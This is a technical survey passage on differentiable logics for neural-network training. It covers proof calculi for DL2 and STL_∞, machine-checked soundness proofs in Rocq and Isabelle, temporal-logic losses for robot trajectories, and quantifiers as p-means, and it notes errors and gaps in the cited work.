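Proof theory studies which formulas follow from others by fixed rules, without calculating any values. Its basic statement is the sequent, written A, B ⊢ C, with assumptions on the left and conclusions on the right. In DL2, a sequent holds if the sum of the values on the left is at most the sum on the right, which means that the total loss of the conclusions is at most that of the assumptions. So deriving A, B ⊢ C guarantees that the loss of C is at most the loss of A plus the loss of B.

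A calculus is a set of rules for deriving sequents, starting from simple ones such as A ⊢ A. It is sound if every sequent the rules can derive holds. The proof shows that, for each rule, the conclusion holds whenever the premises do. This differs from the soundness in adequacy, which is about how a formula's value compares with its ordinary true-or-false reading.

DL2 allows weakening, which adds an assumption, because adding a value of at most 0 cannot raise the sum on the left. It does not allow contraction, which merges two copies of an assumption. If A has the value −1 and C has the value −1.5, then A, A ⊢ C holds because −2 ≤ −1.5, but A ⊢ C does not hold because −1 > −1.5. Contraction fails because addition is not idempotent, which is also why a repeated condition counts twice in training.

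Of any two truth values, one is at least as large as the other, but a single sequent cannot express this. The calculi therefore use hypersequents, which are lists of sequents separated by bars. A hypersequent holds if at least one of its sequents does. For example, "A ⊢ B | B ⊢ A" always holds, although which sequent holds depends on the values of A and B.

The communication rule makes this derivable. From the two premises

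Q1, R1 ⊢ P and Q2, R2 ⊢ S

it derives

Q1, Q2 ⊢ P | R1, R2 ⊢ S.

For the proof in DL2, let each letter also stand for the total value of its formulas. The premises mean that Q1 + R1 ≤ P and Q2 + R2 ≤ S. There are two cases:

- If Q2 ≤ R1, then Q1 + Q2 ≤ Q1 + R1 ≤ P, so the left sequent holds.
- If Q2 > R1, then R1 + R2 < Q2 + R2 ≤ S, so the right sequent holds.

The premises may also include a list of other sequents. If one of those holds, the conclusion holds too, because it contains the same sequent.

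With Q1 = −1, R1 = −2, P = −3, Q2 = −4, R2 = −1 and S = −5, both premises hold exactly. The left half of the conclusion holds because −5 ≤ −3, but the right half fails because −3 > −5. The rule would therefore be wrong if it required both halves to hold.

The rule gives "B ⊢ A | A ⊢ B" when applied to A ⊢ A and B ⊢ B. The rules for implication and "or" then give "(A implies B) or (B implies A)". This formula, called prelinearity, is characteristic of logics whose truth values lie on a line.

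### New calculi for DL2 and STL_∞

Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic already had calculi with soundness proofs on paper. Affeldt and colleagues give the first machine-checked versions, which take up 2,354 lines, about a quarter of the development. The existing calculi use only a few connectives, so they also derive rules for the others, except product logic's ⊕. To derive the rule for ⊙ in Łukasiewicz logic, they need a variant of the implication rule that published proofs often use implicitly.

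The calculi for DL2 and STL_∞ are new. DL2's calculus includes addition, the minimum, the maximum and the new implication. It omits DL2's multiplication for "or" because DL2 has no negation that could link multiplication to addition. The calculus therefore doesn't cover specifications that use the original "or", such as the head-on rule for ACAS Xu, unless the maximum replaces the multiplication.

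In STL_∞, a sequent holds if the minimum value on the left is at most the maximum value on the right. Most of its rules are those of Gödel logic, and contraction is allowed because repeating a value does not change the minimum. The calculus has no negation because the usual rules, which would derive any B from A and "not A", are unsound. If A has the value 1, then "not A" has the value −1, so the minimum on the left is −1. The sequent fails if B has the value −5, since −1 is greater than −5.

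The soundness proof for STL_∞ is mathematically close to the one for Gödel logic but took more manual work. The unit for the minimum has to be ∞, so the proof uses real numbers extended with −∞ and ∞. Rocq's automatic procedures for inequalities do not handle these extended numbers, so the authors had to prove every inequality by hand.

STL_ν has no calculus, and one is hard to design because the value of a conjunction depends on how its parts are grouped. As a result, the usual rule that turns two assumptions A and B into the single assumption "A and B" can make a valid inference invalid. With ν = 1, a list of assumptions worth −0.5, −2.0 and −2.0 has the value −1.80, which is low enough to support a conclusion worth −1.7. Combining the last two assumptions first gives −2.0, and combining this with −0.5 gives −1.66, which is too high. The authors suggest borrowing ideas from the non-associative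 Lambek calculus, a system from linguistics in which grouping matters.

### What does weak completeness leave open?

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a calculus with no rules is sound. Completeness is the converse, meaning that the rules can derive everything that always holds. For DL2 and STL_∞, Affeldt and colleagues prove only what they call weak completeness, which means that the calculus can derive the relevant laws of a residuated lattice, such as associativity and distributivity. They exclude the residuation law, which they treat as a fact about the values.

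This test is useful because a calculus that could not derive one of these laws would be incomplete. A calculus that passes may still be unable to derive other valid sequents. Cut elimination, the standard result that proofs never need to go through intermediate formulas, is also left for later. Programs that search for proofs rely on it to limit what they have to try.

Even a complete calculus of this kind would not include arithmetic. In DL2, "s ≤ t, t ≤ u ⊢ s ≤ u" always holds, because the amount by which s exceeds u is at most the sum of the violations of the two premises. The rules treat each comparison as an indivisible formula, so they cannot derive this. Someone reasoning about a network's outputs would need additional rules for numbers.

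### Errors in the earlier proofs

The 2024 paper lists three problems that the formalisation exposed:

- Ślusarz and colleagues had treated Yager logic as sound by analogy with other fuzzy logics. It is a generalisation of Łukasiewicz logic, which is unsound.
- They had also assumed without proof that the scaled comparison stays between 0 and 1. Without the lower limit that the Rocq version adds, "3 ≤ −2" would have the value 1 − 5/1 = −4.
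- Varnai and Dimarogonas's proof of shadow-lifting omitted the negative case and did not mention L'Hôpital's rule.

These errors are all shallow. The proof for Yager logic was wrong because many cases looked alike and people stopped checking each one. The rescaling error would have affected users directly, because a single comparison far below 0 could dominate the loss.

A Rocq proof applies to the definitions in the Rocq files, which can differ from the formulas printed in a paper. The 2024 paper reports a machine-checked proof that Gödel and product logic are sound for formulas with comparisons. With the printed definition of comparison, they are not sound, because the false statement "−1 ≤ −3" gets the value 1, which means true. The files must therefore use a different formula. Dividing by |s + t| instead of s + t would fix the printed one.

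The 2026 table has a similar problem with Yager logic's "or". De Morgan's law requires "not (A ⊙ B)" to have the same value as "(not A) or (not B)". At r = 2, with A and B both at 0.8, the printed formulas give about 0.041 for one and 0.029 for the other. The printed "or" matches the negation that the 2024 version used, 1 − a. Either the files define one of these operations differently or the table's entry for Yager logic is wrong.

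Affeldt and colleagues make a clearer mistake in an argument that was not checked in Rocq, which explains why Yager logic may have no calculus. They calculate that prelinearity has a value of about 0.86 when both formulas have the value 0.5 and r = 2, but the formula they use gives 0.71. That formula also differs from the implication in their table. With the table's implication, prelinearity always holds, because the implication has the value 1 whenever the premise is no truer than the conclusion.

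The open entry for Yager logic may be easy to settle. The authors note that Yager logic is isomorphic to Łukasiewicz logic. The function 1 − (1 − x)^r preserves the order of truth values and turns Yager's ⊙ and implication into those of Łukasiewicz. The Łukasiewicz calculus should therefore also be sound for Yager logic.

### What the 2026 version leaves out

The extension omits some results of the 2024 paper, in which Affeldt and colleagues also proved soundness in the true-or-false sense for DL2 and STL_ν, provided that formulas contain no negation. For STL_ν they tried three definitions before settling on one that counts values of at least 0 as true. The 2026 version changes the negation of three fuzzy logics and adds implication, so the old proofs do not automatically apply to the new definitions. Affeldt and colleagues leave adequacy with comparisons for future work.

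Both versions omit scale-invariance and weak smoothness. They also omit the impossibility theorem about associativity, idempotence and shadow-lifting, which the authors cite from Varnai and Dimarogonas but do not formalise.

The formulas in Rocq have no "for all", which is the most important omission for training. They describe one input at a time, but every property in the experiments applies to a whole region of inputs. *Quantifiers for Differentiable Logics in Rocq (Extended Abstract)* explores how to add quantifiers.

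## What else has been mechanised, and what does it guarantee for a trained network?

The Rocq proofs cover the formulas of each logic, so a programmer still has to write the code that computes the loss and its gradient. Mark Chevallier, Jacques Fleuriot and others at the University of Edinburgh define a loss in another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, and prove that it fits the logic and that its derivative is correct. Isabelle then generates the code from the same definitions.

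*Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot, 2022) presented the first version. An earlier team had trained path-planning networks with temporal logic, but its code was incomplete and did not match the mathematics in its paper.

### A loss for statements about time

The Edinburgh group's first logic, linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), describes how things change from one time step to the next. A trace is a finite list of states, such as a robot's position at each of 100 steps. A formula can contain comparisons, "and", "or", "always A", "eventually A", "next A" and "A until B". At the last step "next A" is false because there is no next step, so the logic also has a weak "next", which is true at that step.

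Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, rebuilt the method for tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays that machine-learning programs use. This made it at least ten times faster. In their loss, lower values are truer. The ordinary minimum and maximum have kinks, so the loss uses smooth versions with a parameter γ:

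- max_γ(a, b) = γ × ln(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ))
- min_γ(a, b) = −γ × ln(e^(−a/γ) + e^(−b/γ))

These approach the ordinary maximum and minimum as γ approaches 0. The first is the same function as QLL's "and" with hardness p = 1/γ. The main rules are:

| Formula | Loss at the current step |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max_γ(a − b, 0) |
| a ≠ b | e^(−(a − b)²/(2γ²)) |
| A and B | max_γ of the two losses |
| A or B | min_γ of the two losses |
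| next A | the loss of A at the next step, or 1 if there is none |
| always A | max_γ of the loss of A now and the loss of "always A" from the next step, or 0 if there is none |
| eventually A | min_γ of the loss of A now and the loss of "eventually A" from the next step, or 1 if there is none |
| A until B | min_γ of the loss of B now and a second number: max_γ of the loss of A now and the loss of "A until B" from the next step, or 0 if there is none |

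As in DL2, negation has no numerical rule. A separate function rewrites "not A" as an equivalent formula without "not".

Suppose that a robot's distance from its goal is 3, then 1, then 0.2, and that γ is 0. The condition "distance ≤ 0.5" has losses of 2.5, 0.5 and 0 at the three steps. The loss for "eventually" is the smallest of these, 0, so the robot has reached its goal. The loss for "always" is the largest, 2.5.

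### Soundness and derivatives hold at different settings

The Isabelle development also contains a function, EVAL, that gives each formula its ordinary true-or-false value. Chevallier and colleagues prove a soundness theorem, which is that the loss tends to 0 as γ tends to 0 exactly when EVAL returns "true". They first show, by induction over the formula and the steps of the trace, that at γ = 0 the loss is 0 exactly when the formula is true. They then prove that the loss is continuous in γ, which extends the result to the limit.

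A second theorem is about the function that computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every number in the trace. Isabelle checks that this function agrees with the chain rule for each operator. The theorem requires γ to be positive because the kinks return at γ = 0.

So no single value of γ has both guarantees. With a positive γ, the true statement "3 ≤ 3" has a loss of γ ln 2 instead of 0. The statement "1 ≤ 3 or 1 ≤ 3" has a loss of about −γ ln 2 when γ is small. The 2022 paper required the loss never to be negative, but the 2025 theorem guarantees this only at γ = 0. The authors suggest reducing γ gradually during training.

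They also prove that "and" and "or" are commutative and associative at every γ, but idempotent only in the limit as γ → 0. The loss of "A and A" is γ ln 2 higher than that of A. This "and" also has shadow-lifting, because max_γ has a slope of 1/2 in each conjunct's loss when the two losses are equal, but the Isabelle proofs do not yet include shadow-lifting. These properties are consistent with the impossibility result about associativity, idempotence and shadow-lifting.

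### From proofs to a program

Isabelle translates the definitions into the programming language OCaml through a small layer of trusted rules. PyTorch calls the resulting loss function when it evaluates a path and the derivative function when it computes gradients. No one has to copy the formulas by hand, a step that could let an error such as the missing term in the printed STL_ν derivative into a program.

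The proofs cover only part of the gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the trace. PyTorch computes how the trace depends on the network's weights, and a hand-written function turns the path into the quantities in the formula, such as the distance from an obstacle.

The real numbers in the proofs also become floating-point numbers, which have limited precision and range. In the usual 64-bit format, e^x overflows when x exceeds about 709.8. With γ = 0.005, computing max_γ directly from its definition fails if either input exceeds about 3.55.

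Chevallier and colleagues therefore give Isabelle an alternative formula, which they prove equal to the original for real numbers. For a < b, the printed version is

γ × (a/γ + ln(1 + e^((b − a)/γ))).

This works for 10 and 11, where the original overflows, but it still fails when the two numbers differ by more than 3.55. At γ = 0.001, a difference of 0.71 is enough. The authors tried values of γ down to 0.001 and found that 0.005 was the lowest to give stable results, and overflow may be part of the reason. Taking out the larger number instead of the smaller would make the exponent negative and prevent the overflow. The proof of equality is correct, but it applies to real numbers and does not ensure that a computer can evaluate the formula without overflow.

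### Do the trained paths obey their constraints?

In the main experiment, a network learned to imitate a demonstrated path of 100 points in a plane. It did not choose the points directly. It set the parameters of a dynamic movement primitive, which models the path as the motion of a damped spring that is pulled towards a goal and pushed by a learned force. After 200 rounds of imitation alone, the group repeated the training with the logical loss added at weight 1, and ran each test for 500 rounds. The five constraints were:

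- Avoid: always stay at least 0.1 from the point (0.4, 0.4).
- Patrol: eventually reach each of two points.
- Until: keep the height at or below 0.4 until the horizontal position is at least 0.6.
- Compound: avoid one disk, touch a point near it and never rise above 0.8.
- Loop: reach one point and then another that lies behind it.

The last column below, derived from the loss rules, gives the highest constraint loss that a 100-point path can have at γ = 0.005 and still satisfy the constraint.

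| Constraint | Imitation loss | Constraint loss | Limit for a satisfying path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0587 | – | – |
| Avoid | 0.0681 | 0.0263 | 0.0265 |
| Patrol | 0.0694 | 0.0448 | 0.0069 |
| Until | 0.0688 | 0.0193 | 0.0265 |
| Compound | 0.0807 | 0.0284 | 0.0300 |
| Loop | 0.0800 | 0.0486 | 0.0069 |

For Avoid, if all 100 comparisons hold, each has a loss of at most γ ln 2, and "always" combines these into a total loss of at most γ ln 201, or 0.0265. The measured loss is just below this limit, so the path may satisfy the constraint. But a path that enters the disk by about 0.02 at a single step can have the same loss.

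The Patrol and Loop losses are far above their limits, so those paths do not satisfy their formulas. The Patrol loss implies that at least one target is more than 0.04 from all 100 positions on the path. Chevallier and colleagues judged from plots that most of the constraints held, and they expected slight violations because the imitation loss pulls the path back towards the demonstration. The formula is also part of the problem, because it requires a distance of exactly 0. An engineer who would accept a distance of 0.05 should write that number into the property.

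Other tests showed gaps between the formula and its intended meaning. When the group adjusted the points of a path directly, with no limit on speed, the path crossed the forbidden disk between two time steps. None of its points lay inside the disk, so the loss was correctly 0. Adding limits on speed and acceleration made the path go around the disk.

To make two loops, a path had to visit four points in a fixed order. Four nested "eventually" operators express this order exactly, but each training step then took over 70 times as long as with two separate nested pairs. The faster formula also allows other orders, and when the path's points were adjusted directly, they followed a wrong order. With movement primitives, the network still produced the double loop, probably because the primitives favour smooth curves, but the formula did not guarantee it.

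### GradSTL and real time

*GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to signal temporal logic, where formulas refer to real time, as in "at some time between 5 and 10 seconds from now, v exceeds 20". Earlier differentiable versions either left out parts of the language or assumed equally spaced measurements. GradSTL allows measurements at any spacing and temporal operators nested in any way.

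It does this by moving the time window as it goes through the measurements. Suppose they were taken at 0, 2.3, 3.9, 7.7, 9.1 and 11.4 seconds. The window starts as [5, 10]. At 2.3 seconds it is [2.7, 7.7], and at 7.7 seconds it is [−2.7, 2.3]. A measurement counts when its window contains 0, so only those at 7.7 and 9.1 seconds count. If v first exceeds 20 at 11.4 seconds, the formula is false.

GradSTL uses truth values, where higher is truer. Isabelle has checked that, in the limit γ → 0, a positive value means the formula is true and a negative value means it is false. A value of exactly 0 does not determine whether the formula is true. Isabelle has also checked the derivative for every positive γ.

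The paper's Boolean rule for "always" has an "and" where it should have an "or". As printed, it would make "always" false for nearly every signal with several measurements in the window. The corresponding numerical rule has the "or", so the "and" is probably a misprint in the paper rather than an error in the Isabelle files.

The numerical rule has a weakness that neither theorem excludes. To represent whether the window has opened, it uses x, the time left until the window opens, and combines x with the truth value of the condition. For "always A", each measurement contributes the smooth maximum of x and the value of A. Suppose that a robot must always obey a speed limit, starting now, and that it exceeds the limit by 8 after 0.1 seconds but at no other time. Then x is −0.1 and the value of A is −8, so the formula has the value −0.1. The sign is right, but the magnitude is the elapsed time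 rather than the excess speed. Unless γ is large, the derivative of the formula's value with respect to the speed is practically 0, so training does almost nothing to slow the robot down.

In the case study, a simulated robot had 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, take it to a patient's bed and return to its dock without hitting furniture or speeding. The starting path ran in straight lines through the furniture. The group took 50 unevenly spaced measurements of this path and adjusted them 500 times using the gradient from GradSTL. The final path avoided the furniture and visited the required places. The group optimised only this one path and did not train a neural network to work for other rooms or starting points.

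### "For all" as an average

Robustness concerns infinitely many inputs, whereas temporal operators range over finitely many steps. *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning* (Capucci, 2024) proposes a numerical meaning for "for all" and "there exists" over infinite domains. Its truth values run from 0 to ∞, and values of at least 1 count as true. Their negative logarithms are QLL's losses, where values of at most 0 count as true.

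The inputs need a probability distribution, such as the uniform distribution over a ball. If a(x) is the truth value at input x, the quantifiers are the p-means

- "there exists": (average of a(x)^p)^(1/p)
- "for all": (average of a(x)^(−p))^(−1/p).

A larger p gives more weight to the highest values in the first formula and to the lowest in the second. Suppose that a property has the value 4 on 99% of a ball and 0.1 on the remaining 1%. "For all" then has these values:

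| p | Value of "for all" | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.88 | true |
| 2 | 0.97 | false |
| 5 | 0.25 | false |
| ∞ | 0.1 | false |

So at p = 1 the quantified statement is true even though one input in a hundred is a counterexample. A verifier would reject the same network. Even at p = ∞, the quantifier is unaffected by violations on sets of probability 0, such as a single point. This matters little for a ReLU network and a uniform distribution over a ball, because the outputs change continuously, so if one point clearly violates the property, nearby points do too.

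A p-mean can be estimated from random inputs, without searching for the worst one. But 100 random points miss the bad 1% of the ball about 37% of the time, and the estimate is then 4 for every p.

In return, several laws of ordinary logic hold exactly. "For all x, A(x)" equals "not (there exists x such that not A(x))". If A does not depend on x, "for all x, B(x) implies A" equals "(there exists x such that B(x)) implies A". Implication is division here, so the second law only means that a constant can be moved outside the average.

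In QLL, "for all" also distributes over "and" when both use the same p, so "for all x, A and B" equals "(for all x, A) and (for all x, B)". This holds because "and" adds a^(−p) and b^(−p) before taking the root, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. When "for all" means the worst value, the minimum is the only "and" with this property.

Capucci did not find a matching account of proof. Under the natural definition, A entails B to the degree that "for all x, A(x) implies B(x)" is true, but such steps cannot be chained. For example, suppose p = 1 and there are two equally likely inputs, where A has the values 3.24 and 0.01, B has 1.8 and 0.1, and C has 1 and 1. Then A entails B with the value 1.05, and B entails C with the same value, but A entails C only with the value 0.62, which counts as false. Capucci planned to sketch a different construction for the first-order logic in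 a December 2025 seminar, *A Second Taste of Quantitative Logic* (Capucci, 2025).

### How much of this has reached Rocq?

*Quantifiers for Quantitative Logics in Coq*, by Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues, describes a project to formalise these quantifiers. They had defined p-means in Rocq, including the cases where p is 0 or infinite, and were working on proofs of ten properties. Along the way, they had to extend a standard inequality in the library to infinite values, and they found a bug in the library's power function.

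One of the ten properties cannot be proved as printed. It says that, for every p, the p-mean over part of a domain is at most the p-mean over the whole domain. But if a statement has the value 4 on half of the domain and 2 on the other half, "for all" with p = 1 gives 4 on the first half and 2.67 on the whole domain. The value on the first half should be higher, because "for all" is easier to satisfy over fewer inputs.

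The resulting publication, *Quantifiers for Differentiable Logics in Rocq* (Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), which the previous section mentioned, presents soundness and completeness as goals, not results. Catalogues list it both as a 2025 extended abstract and as a 2026 paper, but the two entries have the same page numbers and identifier.

Work on QLL without quantifiers is more advanced. Capucci and colleagues prove on paper that its calculus has cut elimination and that a formula's loss corresponds exactly to how well the network satisfies it. They credit Janis Bailitis with mechanising the logic but do not say which of these theorems the mechanisation includes.

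### From the property to the trained weights

A guarantee for a trained network would need every step from the property to the final weights to be correct. The table shows which of the first three steps each project has proved correct.

| Project | Loss agrees with property | Derivative is correct | Program follows the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTLf in Isabelle | yes, as γ → 0 | yes, for γ > 0 | generated by Isabelle |
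| GradSTL | yes, as γ → 0 | yes, for γ > 0 | generated by Isabelle |
| DL2, STL_ν and fuzzy logics in Rocq | for some logics, in the 2024 version | only slopes of "and" at equal conjuncts | outside the proofs |
| Quantifiers in Rocq | a goal | not claimed | outside the proofs |
| QLL | on paper, without quantifiers | not claimed | outside the proofs |

Vehicle connects the steps differently by generating the loss and the verifier queries from the same specification. According to Affeldt and colleagues, the types in the specification direct both translations. However, when users supply their own logic, Vehicle requires only its operations, not a proof that they fit together. Even the sample logic with "equal" and "not equal" reversed meets the required format. Vehicle's link to Agda covers the step after verification, as in the proof about the simulated car.

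None of the projects in the table proves anything about the later steps, which are floating-point arithmetic, the optimiser and the weights it produces. The soundness theorem establishes what a loss near 0 means as γ shrinks, but not that training will reach such a loss. It is therefore weaker than the 2022 claim by Chevallier and colleagues that soundness guarantees that the loss "will enforce the intended behaviour during training".

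Training can fail even when the loss is sound and its derivative is correct, because the correct derivative may be 0. In the LTLf rules, "eventually" compares the losses along the path with the value 1 at the end of the trace. If a robot stays at least 1.5 metres from its goal, the smallest of these values is 1, which does not depend on the path. With γ = 0.005, the gradient is then almost 0. The experiments avoided this problem because their distances were mostly below 1, but it would appear if the same paths were measured in centimetres.

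The optimiser can also stop at a compromise between the two losses, as it did in the one-weight example even though the gradient was exact at every step. The Patrol path is similar because moving closer to its targets would have increased the imitation loss.

Finally, the loss covers only the traces or inputs on which a program evaluates it. Running EVAL on one finished path gives a definite answer without smoothing, but the same network may produce a different path from another starting point. To cover a whole region of starting points or images, someone has to run a verifier on the final weights or prove a theorem about them. The proof applies only to those weights, so engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain or round the network.
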